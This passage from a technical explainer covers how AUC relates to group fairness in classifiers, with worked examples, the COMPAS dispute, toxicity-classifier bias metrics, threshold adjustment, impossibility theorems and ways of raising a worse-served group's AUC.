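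The sum runs over every ordered pair of groups g and h. AUC(g, h) compares positives from g with negatives from h, so it is a within-group AUC when g and h are the same. If group g makes up a share s of the population and has base rate π, and the population's base rate is π̄, then g contains a fraction sπ / π̄ of all positives and s(1 − π) / (1 − π̄) of all negatives.

If groups A and B are the same size, with base rates of 50% and 10%, group A has 5/6 of the positives but only 5/14 of the negatives. The weights are:

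| Positive from | Negative from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.298 |
| A | B | 0.536 |
| B | A | 0.060 |
| B | B | 0.107 |

More than half the weight is on pairs of a positive from A and a negative from B. A score that depends only on group membership, say 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, gets all of these pairs right. It gets every pair of a positive from B and a negative from A wrong, and ties on the rest. Both within-group AUCs are 0.5, but the pooled AUC is

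0.536 × 1 + 0.060 × 0 + (0.298 + 0.107) × 0.5 = 0.74

Base rates therefore affect the pooled AUC. If both groups had the same base rate, this score's pooled AUC would be 0.5. Group sizes also affect it. If group B made up 90% of the population, the pooled AUC would be 0.65.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* points out that inconsistent rankings between groups can also lower the pooled AUC, even when the model ranks people well within each group. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give an extreme example. Their score ranks every positive above every negative in the same group, but it also ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the next. With K equal groups and base rates of 50%, its pooled AUC is ½ + 1/(2K), which is 0.75 for two groups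 and 0.67 for three.

This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second score has an AUC of 0.71 in every group and in every mixture of groups. The first score beats it within each group and in any mixture of two groups, but loses in an equal mixture of three. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are, using 11,019 answers from four tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method won within all four tasks but lost in some mixture of them. The researchers removed all 66 reversals by giving each method a similar distribution of scores in every task, but they warn that this can discard real information about which groups have higher risk.

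They recommend choosing the measure by how people will use the scores. An average of within-group AUCs is appropriate if each ranking stays within one group, and a pooled AUC if one score ranks everybody. An analyst can compute all the components and their weights in Python:

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

positives = data[data["outcome"] == 1]
negatives = data[data["outcome"] == 0]

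for g, p in positives.groupby("group"):
    for h, n in negatives.groupby("group"):
        both = pd.concat([p, n])
        auc = roc_auc_score(both["outcome"], both["score"])
        weight = len(p) / len(positives) * len(n) / len(negatives)
        print(g, h, auc, weight)
```

### Correct risks can produce a large cross-group gap

It is tempting to treat a difference between the two cross-group AUCs as a sign of bias. The running example shows why this can be a mistake. For normal scores, Kallus and Zhou give the formula

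AUC(g, h) = Φ( (mean of g's positives − mean of h's negatives) / √(sum of the two variances) )

The table shows the results for three versions of the scores. The first column uses the raw scores, and the second adds 0.5 to every score in group B, as a different scanner might. The third converts the raw scores into correct probabilities for each group, using the offset of −2.2 for group B.

| | Raw scores | Group B raised by 0.5 | Correct probabilities |
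|---|---|---|---|
| AUC within A, and within B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| A's positives over B's negatives | 0.856 | 0.760 | 0.982 |
| B's positives over A's negatives | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.510 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.903 |

The cross-group AUCs in the second column show that negatives in group B now outrank positives in group A more often than they should. The AUC gap and ABROCA do not detect this fault.

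The third column has a much larger gap, 0.47, although every prediction is correct. A typical positive in group B has a raw score of 1.5, which means a risk of 25%. A typical negative in group A has a raw score of 0, which means about the same risk. Nobody can tell from the available information which of these two people is more likely to have the outcome, so a correct model ranks them about equally, which is why the cross-group AUC is 0.510.

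Closing the gap would mean removing the offset, which would lower the pooled AUC from 0.903 to 0.856 and raise group B's average prediction from 10% back to 35%. A cross-group gap can therefore come from either a fault in the scores or a real difference in risk, so an analyst who finds one should check calibration within each group.

Kallus and Zhou also caution that when base rates differ, treating the gap as unfair assumes that people should be compared by drawing equally from each group's positives or negatives, rather than in proportion to how many there are. To illustrate how much distortion it takes to equalize the cross-group AUCs, they tried doing so on four datasets by rescaling one group's scores. The overall AUC changed little, falling at most from 0.798 to 0.779, but they don't present this as a recommendation. *FairPOT* (2025) does make the gap a target, and counts a model as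 fair if the gap is below a chosen tolerance. In the running example, the correct probabilities would fail this standard and the raw scores would meet it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about AUC and fairness concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The published counts give:

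| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, partly on the grounds of "accuracy equity", meaning that the AUCs within each race were similar. ProPublica also found similar values of the concordance index, the survival-data counterpart of AUC, with 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

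Both sides were describing the same data correctly. With a single cutoff, an AUC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. The difference between the two within-group AUCs is then

½ × (gap in true positive rate − gap in false positive rate) = ½ × (0.197 − 0.214) = −0.008

Black defendants had higher rates of both kinds, so the two gaps almost cancel. The cross-group comparison adds them instead:

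½ × (gap in true positive rate + gap in false positive rate) = ½ × (0.197 + 0.214) = 0.206

The probability that a Black defendant who reoffended ranks above a white defendant who did not is 0.743, counting ties as half. For a white defendant who reoffended and a Black defendant who did not, it is only 0.537.

#### What Kallus and Zhou found

Kallus and Zhou examined the full ranking instead of one cutoff. COMPAS scores have only ten levels, so they trained a new logistic regression on the data and tested it on 50 random splits. Their paper codes people who did not reoffend as positives. With reoffenders as positives, which gives the same numbers, the results are:

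| Reoffender | Non-reoffender | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.813 |
| White | Black | 0.604 |

Although the model's within-group AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants, white reoffenders outrank Black non-reoffenders in only 60% of pairs. A Black defendant who would not reoffend therefore has a large risk of being ranked as more dangerous than a white defendant who would. A second model, trained to rank well, gave almost the same results, with cross-group AUCs of 0.827 and 0.599.

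Kallus and Zhou then compared each group with all defendants who had the opposite outcome. White reoffenders ranked above non-reoffenders of any race in 64% of pairs, compared with 77% for Black reoffenders. The gap was smaller for non-reoffenders, who ranked below reoffenders of any race in 78% of pairs if they were white and 70% if they were Black. Kallus and Zhou take this to mean that the main problem is the model's overly lenient scoring of white defendants who go on to reoffend.

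#### How much of the gap comes from base rates

Kallus and Zhou also report that their model is well calibrated within each race, so the gap may resemble the one in the running example. A rough calculation supports this. Assuming ProPublica's base rates, the within-group AUCs above and normally distributed log-odds, perfectly calibrated scores would have cross-group AUCs of about 0.84 and 0.57. That gap of 0.28 is larger than the observed 0.21, so the observed gap is no reason to think that the model overstates Black defendants' risk of a recorded reoffence relative to white defendants'.

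The calculation assumes that both analyses used the same outcome. Kallus and Zhou describe their outcome as violent reoffending, but their sample of 6,167 people is close to the 6,172 in ProPublica's analysis of all reoffending, and much larger than the 4,020 in its analysis of violent crime.

ProPublica's findings are mixed on whether COMPAS inflated Black defendants' scores. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score of 5 or more, after adjusting for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending. But whether someone reoffended is only a crude indicator of their risk, so adjusting for it cannot remove all real differences in risk. In every risk category, Black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants, which is the opposite of what inflated scores would produce.

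ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This error affected precision but barely changed the true and false positive rates, so the cross-group gap at the cutoff should also be about right. The expected gap of 0.28 would stay the same if the error multiplied the odds of reoffending by the same factor in both groups.

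A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests correctly and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Even with correct records, a score cannot in general be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates across groups when their base rates differ.

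#### Other datasets

The three other datasets in the paper also have cross-group gaps. In a model of coronary heart disease, the AUC was 0.768 within each sex, but men who developed the disease outranked women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it outranked men who did not in 73.7%. In a model of income, white high earners outranked Black low earners in 94% of pairs, while Black high earners outranked white low earners in 87%. As with COMPAS, these gaps could come from differences in base rates, faulty scores or both.

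### Online comments that mention an identity

A cross-group AUC is more convincing evidence of a fault when the groups have equal base rates and the outcomes are clear. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, created such a test for Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. A comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. Each group consists of comments that mention a particular identity, regardless of who wrote them.

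For each identity, they compute three AUCs, using all other comments as the background:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the identity.
- **Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC** compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value warns of false positives for the identity.
- **Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the identity with non-toxic background comments. A low value warns of false negatives.

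The first is a within-group AUC and the other two are cross-group AUCs. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the tool on 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates. Half the sentences for each of 50 identity terms were clearly toxic, and half were clearly not. These are some of the results:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, first version | BNSP AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version |
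|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| straight | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among sentences with the same identity term, the first version separated toxic from non-toxic ones almost perfectly. But harmless sentences with the word "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other identities more than half the time. Base rates were equal by design, so they cannot explain this. The developers later added training data to balance how often comments with certain identity terms were toxic, which removed most of the problem on these sentences.

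Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments and had people label all of them for toxicity and 450,000 for the identities they mention. Here the base rates did differ. Of all comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning homosexuality. They call the three AUCs robust to these differences. But a calibrated model that is unsure about a comment may correctly give it a higher probability when it mentions a frequently attacked group. Low BPSN AUCs on real comments are therefore harder to interpret than those on the template sentences.

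The retraining had less effect on real comments. Most measures improved for comments under 100 characters, where the first version had been most biased and the developers had added the most data. Across comments of all lengths, the measures changed much less.

#### Average Equality Gap

A group's scores can be shifted without being shifted enough to put negatives above positives. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compare people who have the same outcome. For positives, the measure is

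Average Equality Gap = ½ − chance that a background positive outscores a subgroup positive

The gap between two groups' positives ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and is zero if neither group's positives tend to score higher. The same formula works for negatives. In the first version of the tool, harmless sentences with the word "queer" had a gap of 0.28, even though the term's BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC was 0.99. With most cutoffs between the toxic and non-toxic scores, such a shift in scores would do no harm.

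In the running example, the gap for group B's positives is 0.14 when a scanner raises the group's scores by 0.5, and −0.35 when the probabilities are correct. As with cross-group AUCs, the correct probabilities produce the gap farther from zero. The measure can be zero even when one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's, as long as neither group's scores tend to be higher.

### One number per group: the group-level AUC

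Cross-group AUCs become hard to read when there are many groups. Ten groups have 90 of them, plus ten within-group AUCs. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single group-level AUC for each group. It is the chance that the positive scores higher than the negative in a random positive-negative pair with at least one member from the group.

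They applied it to PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. Their test set had 166,088 US patients, 2,934 of whom had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by narrowed arteries. They also computed a group-level version of the concordance index, which takes into account when each event happened:

| Group | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
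|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

PREVENT ranks patients about equally well within each racial and ethnic group. The group-level figures differ much more, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they reveal disparities that the within-group figures hide.

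The group-level AUC and concordance index contradict each other. Asian patients have the lowest AUC of the three racial groups and the highest concordance. For patients with public insurance, including comparisons with patients outside the group raises the AUC from 0.676 to 0.825 but lowers the concordance from 0.683 to 0.630. The within-group versions of the two measures never differ by more than 0.02. Wang and colleagues call the patterns "related but not identical", which understates the conflict. One possible cause is that some groups were followed for longer than others. The concordance index uses a pair only if the second person was still under observation when the first had an event, whereas the AUC has no such rule. Until someone explains the conflict, these figures don't show which groups PREVENT works poorly for.

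The group-level AUC also hides the direction of errors, because it combines pairs in which the group's member is the positive with pairs in which that member is the negative. In the running example, correct probabilities give cross-group AUCs of 0.98 and 0.51, but group-level AUCs of 0.91 for group A and 0.92 for group B. With the scanner fault, the group-level AUCs are 0.80 and 0.79. Both groups' values include the same cross-group pairs, so they rise and fall together and differ by only 0.01 in each case. Their level is more informative, since it is above the within-group AUC of 0.856 when the scores are correct and below it when they are faulty.

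Like the pooled AUC, the group-level AUC depends on base rates and group sizes through its weights. Wang and colleagues warn that it is very uncertain for small groups, even in a large dataset.

### Raw or demographically corrected scores

Psychologists have long debated whether to correct test scores for demographic differences. Older people and people with less schooling tend to do worse on screening tests for dementia even when they are healthy. Many clinics therefore convert a raw score into a z-score:

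corrected score = (raw score − average of healthy people in the same group) / their standard deviation

The groups might be age bands or levels of education. The correction keeps people within each group in the same order, but it can change how people from different groups rank against each other, and so change the pooled AUC.

González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, prove when each kind of score is better. They assume that a worse score is always stronger evidence of impairment within a group, and that corrected scores have the same distribution among healthy people in every group. They then compare true positive rates at the same overall false positive rate:

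- The raw score does at least as well if the groups whose healthy members more often fail the test are also those where a person with a raw score exactly at the cutoff is more likely to be impaired.
- The corrected score does at least as well if the groups whose healthy members more often fail are those where a person with a corrected score exactly at the cutoff is less likely to be impaired.

If one of these conditions holds at every false positive rate, the same score also has a pooled AUC at least as high as the other's. The correction makes no difference if people with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of raw scores in every group.

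The z-score correction gives a pooled AUC of 0.856 for all three versions of the running example, because it makes the negatives' scores alike in both groups. The correction lowers the AUC of the correct probabilities from 0.903, since it removes a real difference in risk. It raises the AUC of the scores with the scanner fault from 0.808, since the fault had made the lower-risk group look worse. The AUC of the original raw scores stays at 0.856.

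Neither condition holds if a group's scores are worse and its higher risk justifies only part of the difference. A partially corrected score could then be better than either the raw or the fully corrected one.

#### Age and the Mini-Mental State Examination

Healthy older people score lower than healthy younger people on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a common screening test, and dementia is more common among older people. The raw score should therefore rank people of different ages better than an age-adjusted score, unless age lowers scores so much that, among people with the same score, older people are less likely to have dementia.

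González-Pérez and colleagues tested this on 1,317 people in a US study of ageing, 28% of whom had cognitive impairment. They divided them into four age bands and estimated a lower bound on how much higher the true positive rate is with the raw score than with any age correction that meets their assumptions:

| Score at or below which people fail | False positive rate | Estimated lower bound | Lower 95% confidence limit |
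|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5% | 0.062 | −0.018 |
| 26 | 5.2% | 0.030 | −0.001 |
| 27 | 10.0% | −0.012 | −0.091 |
| 28 | 20.9% | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| 29 | 51.2% | 0.024 | 0.011 |

The advantage is statistically significant only at the two most lenient cutoffs, which flag 20% and 50% of healthy people. At stricter cutoffs, the data are inconclusive. In a second analysis, which assumed normally distributed scores and a linear effect of age, the raw score did better at every false positive rate.

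Supporters of corrections often worry that a shared cutoff labels healthy people as impaired because they are old or had little schooling. Preventing this is a different goal from maximizing pooled AUC. A well-designed correction gives every group the same false positive rate. It does not guarantee equal true positive rates, because it uses only the scores of healthy people. If impairment lowers scores by fewer standard deviations in one group than in another, the test will still miss a larger share of that group's cases.

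## Group-specific thresholds and what each ROC curve allows

If a shared cutoff, or threshold, gives two groups different error rates, one remedy is to give each group its own. A group's ROC curve shows the pairs of true and false positive rates that different cutoffs produce for that group. No cutoff produces a point above the curve, so the curve limits how much the group can benefit from post-processing, which changes only a trained model's scores or cutoffs.

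### One cutoff for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two goals. "Equal opportunity" means that every group has the same true positive rate. In lending, where the positives are people who would repay a loan, this means those people have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. "Equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates.

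Equal opportunity takes one number per group. For a true positive rate of 80%, the cutoff is the score that 80% of the group's positives exceed:

```python
target = 0.80

for name, rows in data.groupby("group"):
    positives = rows.loc[rows["outcome"] == 1, "score"]
    print(name, positives.quantile(1 - target))
```

In a group with only 20 positives, a cutoff chosen this way could easily catch anywhere from about 60% to 95% of future positives.

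When two groups have the same ROC curve, cutoffs that equalize one error rate also equalize the other. Suppose a scanner again adds 0.5 to every score in group B. Raising group B's cutoff from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes the shift, and both groups have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 6.7%.

When the curves differ, separate cutoffs only shift the inequality from one error rate to another. Suppose instead that group B's positives are milder cases with a mean score of 1, so that its AUC is 0.76. Catching half the positives in each group then requires cutoffs of 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, which give false positive rates of 6.7% and 15.9%.

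### Equal error rates through randomization

The two groups have equal false positive and false negative rates only if they share a point on the ROC plot. Randomly assigning a group's members to different cutoffs lets the group reach points off its curve. If a random 60% face one cutoff and the rest face another, the group's rates lie on the straight line between the two cutoffs' points on the curve. Mixing cutoffs this way can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal. Where the curve dips below a straight line between two of its points, mixing can reach that line too.

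The two groups can have equal error rates only where their reachable regions overlap, and the upper edge of that overlap follows the lower ROC curve. With the milder cases in group B, a false positive rate of 20% allows a true positive rate of up to 74% for group A and 56% for group B, so the highest true positive rate they can share is 56%. Group B reaches it with a single cutoff of 0.84. Group A's true positive rate has to be lowered to match, for instance by flagging a random 68% of its members who score above 0.54. This rule misses many of group A's positives that an ordinary cutoff would catch, and it doesn't improve group B's error rates.

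The method of Hardt and colleagues needs up to three numbers per group: two cutoffs and the probability of flagging someone who scores between them. The group with the lower curve usually needs only one cutoff. If the model gives only yes-or-no predictions, four probabilities describe every possible adjustment for two groups: the chance of flagging a person after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group. A linear program finds the best four. Where two curves cross, ordinary cutoffs can give both groups the same error rates without randomization. Groups G and H from the earlier example can both have a false positive rate of 33% and a true positive rate of 67% this way.

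Hardt and colleagues defend the loss in performance as an incentive. A lender that must meet the standard cannot profit from predicting well for only one group, so it has a reason to collect better data on the other. The argument is weaker for a hospital, where much of the harm would fall on patients in group A through missed diagnoses.

### The conflict with calibration

Even groups with identical ROC curves pose a dilemma if their base rates differ. Take the original running example, with groups of equal size and with probabilities that a developer has recalibrated for each group. The table compares three rules:

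| | Act above 50% risk | Equal error rates | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-score cutoff, A and B | 0.75, 2.21 | 1.31, 1.31 | 0.75, 2.64 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 77%, 24% | 57%, 57% | 77%, 13% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 23%, 1.3% | 9.4%, 9.4% | 23%, 0.4% |
| Precision, A and B | 77%, 66% | 86%, 40% | 77%, 77% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.3% | 80.6% | 84.1% |

The first rule applies the same standard to everyone and uses correct probabilities, but it catches 77% of group A's positives and only 24% of group B's. Few people in group B have a risk above 50%, so most of the group's positives come from people with a lower risk.

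The second rule applies the same raw-score cutoff to both groups, chosen for the highest accuracy. That cutoff is 1.31, which corresponds to a 70% risk in group A and a 21% risk in group B. Doctors following this rule would treat someone from group B with a 22% risk but not someone from group A with a 69% risk.

#### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that several fairness criteria cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. The conflict follows from Bayes's theorem. Among the people above a cutoff, the odds of the outcome are

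precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × true positive rate / false positive rate

Solving for the false positive rate gives

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their base-rate odds. The only exceptions are rules that produce no false positives or no true positives.

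In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending were about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would therefore be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, but the observed ratio was 1.9. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) calls the gaps that ProPublica found a direct consequence of using an instrument without predictive bias on groups with different base rates. The identity supports the slightly weaker claim that equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable but did not determine which rate would differ or by how much. Chouldechova also warns that such an instrument can still do disproportionate harm if a high score brings a stricter penalty.

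#### The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that needs no cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let a group have base rate π, and let x be the average score of its positives and y that of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so πx + (1 − π)y = π, which gives

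y = π / (1 − π) × (1 − x)

If calibrated probabilities have the same average for positives in both groups, and the same average for negatives, then both groups must have the same proportion of positives. The only exception is a model that gives every positive a probability of 1 and every negative a probability of 0. In the running example, the calibrated probabilities average 69% for positives in group A and 32% in group B. For negatives, they average 31% and 8%.

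Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

They make a case for each condition without recommending any. If a score of 60% corresponds to different risks in different groups, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. However, negatives in a group with higher average scores have done nothing to deserve those scores. The first argument matters more when a decision is meant to benefit the person, as with medical treatment, because the right choice then depends on that person's risk. The second matters more for punishments, where people who would not reoffend have a strong claim not to be detained.

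### What it costs to satisfy several criteria

Since exact agreement is usually impossible, some methods aim for small gaps on several criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, work directly on the ROC plot:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve on data kept aside for the purpose, and bridge any dents.
2. Choose a reachable point for each group so that overall accuracy is as high as possible and the gaps stay within a set tolerance.
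3. Randomize some decisions so that each group ends up at its chosen point.

Most criteria are linear in the true and false positive rates, so a linear program can carry out the second step. Precision is a ratio, so the method fixes a target precision, solves the program, and repeats this for many targets.

The tests used COMPAS data with two groups and census income data with five. The goal was to keep the gap between groups to at most 0.05 for each of these measures: the share of people flagged, both error rates, and precision. The table includes an earlier method that controls only the share flagged. The last column covers the share of unflagged people who are actually positive, which neither method controls.

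| Data and method | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision | Gap in positives among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no correction | 68% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, share flagged only | 67% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS, all four criteria | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
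| Census, no correction | 79% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Census, share flagged only | 78% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Census, all four criteria | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Controlling the share flagged lowered accuracy by one percentage point and shrank most of the gaps in error rates, but it widened the gap in precision. Controlling precision as well lowered accuracy by another six to nine points. A better algorithm would hardly help, because even an idealized version with access to the test outcomes reached only 62% and 69% accuracy. The remaining inequality shifted to the measure in the last column, where the gap roughly tripled on the census data and grew fivefold on COMPAS. When Jiang and Dobriban controlled that gap too, along with precision and the true positive rate, accuracy on the census data fell from 78% to 57%, even with the tolerance loosened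 to 0.10. The gap in false positive rate rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, aim for similar error rates at every cutoff, so that users can change the cutoff later without redoing the correction. Their algorithm leaves the lower ROC curve unchanged and uses randomization to pull the higher one down until corresponding points on the two curves are within a chosen distance. They prove that no other post-processing method loses less AUC under certain conditions, one of which is that the curves do not cross in the range that matters.

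Accuracy fell by at most about 2% across their experiments. For a logistic regression that predicts income from census data, the ROC curves for women and men were up to 0.08 apart, and bringing them within 0.05 of each other lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Women had the higher curve, so the algorithm made predictions worse for women and left those for men unchanged.

### Legal limits on using group membership

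Separate cutoffs, like separate offsets, require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and the law sometimes forbids using that information. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, note that FICO also may not base its widely used American credit score on characteristics such as race, gender or marital status.

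Whether group-specific cutoffs are legal depends on the country and the type of decision, so a developer needs legal advice before adopting them. Where the law prohibits them, a developer may still be able to use group membership to test a model, or to train one that does not take it as an input.

### Raising the lower AUC

Separate cutoffs, like offsets, don't change the AUC within any group. To raise the AUC of the worse-served group, a developer has to change the model's data or training method.

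#### Better features

Fong and colleagues propose fairAUC, a procedure for deciding which additional features to buy or collect. Each round, it identifies the group with the lower AUC, estimates how much each available feature would raise that AUC, and adds the one with the largest estimated gain. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process until the groups' AUCs are close enough.

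The estimate needs only means, variances and covariances, which a data vendor can calculate without handing over the data. It assumes that scores and features are normally distributed among positives and among negatives. As in the running example, the AUC of each is then Φ(d), where the separation d is the difference between the two means divided by the square root of the summed variances. If a new feature is uncorrelated with the existing score within each class, the best combination of the two has an AUC of

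Φ( √(d² of the score + d² of the feature) )

With the milder cases, the separation is 0.71 in group B and 1.06 in group A. To raise group B's AUC from 0.76 to 0.856, the new feature would need a separation of 0.79 in that group, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.79 on its own. A feature that mostly repeats information already in the score would help much less.

Fong and colleagues compared fairAUC with two other ways of choosing features, using simulated data on 20,000 people, 30% of them in the smaller group. Choosing the features that most improved overall AUC left the smaller group with a lower AUC in every round, even with a separate model for each group. Choosing whichever feature left the smallest gap kept the groups' AUCs equal, but both stayed low because the chosen features were uninformative. FairAUC soon raised the smaller group's AUC to match the larger group's, though overall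 AUC was modestly lower. The results were similar for predictions of violent reoffending among defendants under and over 25, although the estimates were imprecise.

A new feature can raise the better-served group's AUC more than the other group's, so fairAUC sometimes widens the gap. Fong and colleagues offer a version that prevents this by adding random noise to the feature for the group that would otherwise end up with the higher AUC. Neither group's AUC falls, but that group gains less than it could have. The cost of data may be a more practical obstacle, since one vendor charged $80 per 1,000 people for about 550 basic features and more than $15,000 per 1,000 for everything it had.

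#### More data

If the training data contains too few records from the worse-served group, collecting more seems the natural remedy. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested how well this works using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added as many as 1,000 more from the same hospital or another, and measured the change in accuracy by race.

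The effects were erratic. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". That group made up about 5% of the hospital's patients, or roughly 20 in a test set of 400, so some of the variation must be noise. Neither the number of additional patients from a group, nor their share of the new data, nor the similarity between the new patients and the original ones predicted whether the group would benefit.

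Accuracy did improve when the new data brought the model's flag rate for a group closer to the group's base rate. But changing the cutoff could have the same effect, so this finding gives little evidence about how to raise a group's AUC.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models, using 200 patients they had held back, and conclude that choosing data well and recalibrating generally works best. Their averages are more mixed:

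| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best added source | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best added source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst added source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst added source, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Only white patients did better with recalibration in both cases. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst outcome worse. A developer who adds data from elsewhere should therefore test each source separately and check every group's AUC before and after adding it.

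#### Training for the lowest AUC

A third option is to change the goal of training. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) train a model to maximize its lowest group AUC. With two groups, there are four AUCs, two within groups and two across groups. The algorithm alternates between improving the model on a weighted sum of the four and shifting weight towards whichever is currently lowest. It uses group membership only during training.

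On the income and bank-marketing data, the method kept over 99% of the overall AUC that ordinary training achieved. On the COMPAS and credit-default data, its overall AUC was slightly higher than ordinary training's. Forcing all four AUCs to be equal produced similar fairness but a much larger loss in overall AUC.

When base rates differ, including the cross-group AUCs can make this method favour scores that ignore the difference in risk. In the running example, the lowest of the four AUCs is 0.51 for the correct probabilities and 0.856 for the raw scores, so the method would favour the raw scores. A developer who cares only about within-group AUCs can leave out the cross-group ones, but when Yang and colleagues did this on the income data, the gap between the within-group AUCs shrank only slightly.

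Such training also depends on accurate group labels. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) switched up to half of the group labels in the income training data. The AUC gaps on the test data grew as they switched more labels.

### Equality by making everyone worse off

Wu and colleagues point out that a model with an AUC of 0.5 for every group trivially satisfies a requirement of equal AUCs. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied several bias-reduction methods, with default settings, to a model that predicts whether people have a high income, and one method came close to this trivial solution. "Fair representations" replaces the features with new ones that are meant to carry no information about gender, while adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second one trained to predict gender from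 the first model's output.

| | Original model | Fair representations | Adversarial debiasing | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
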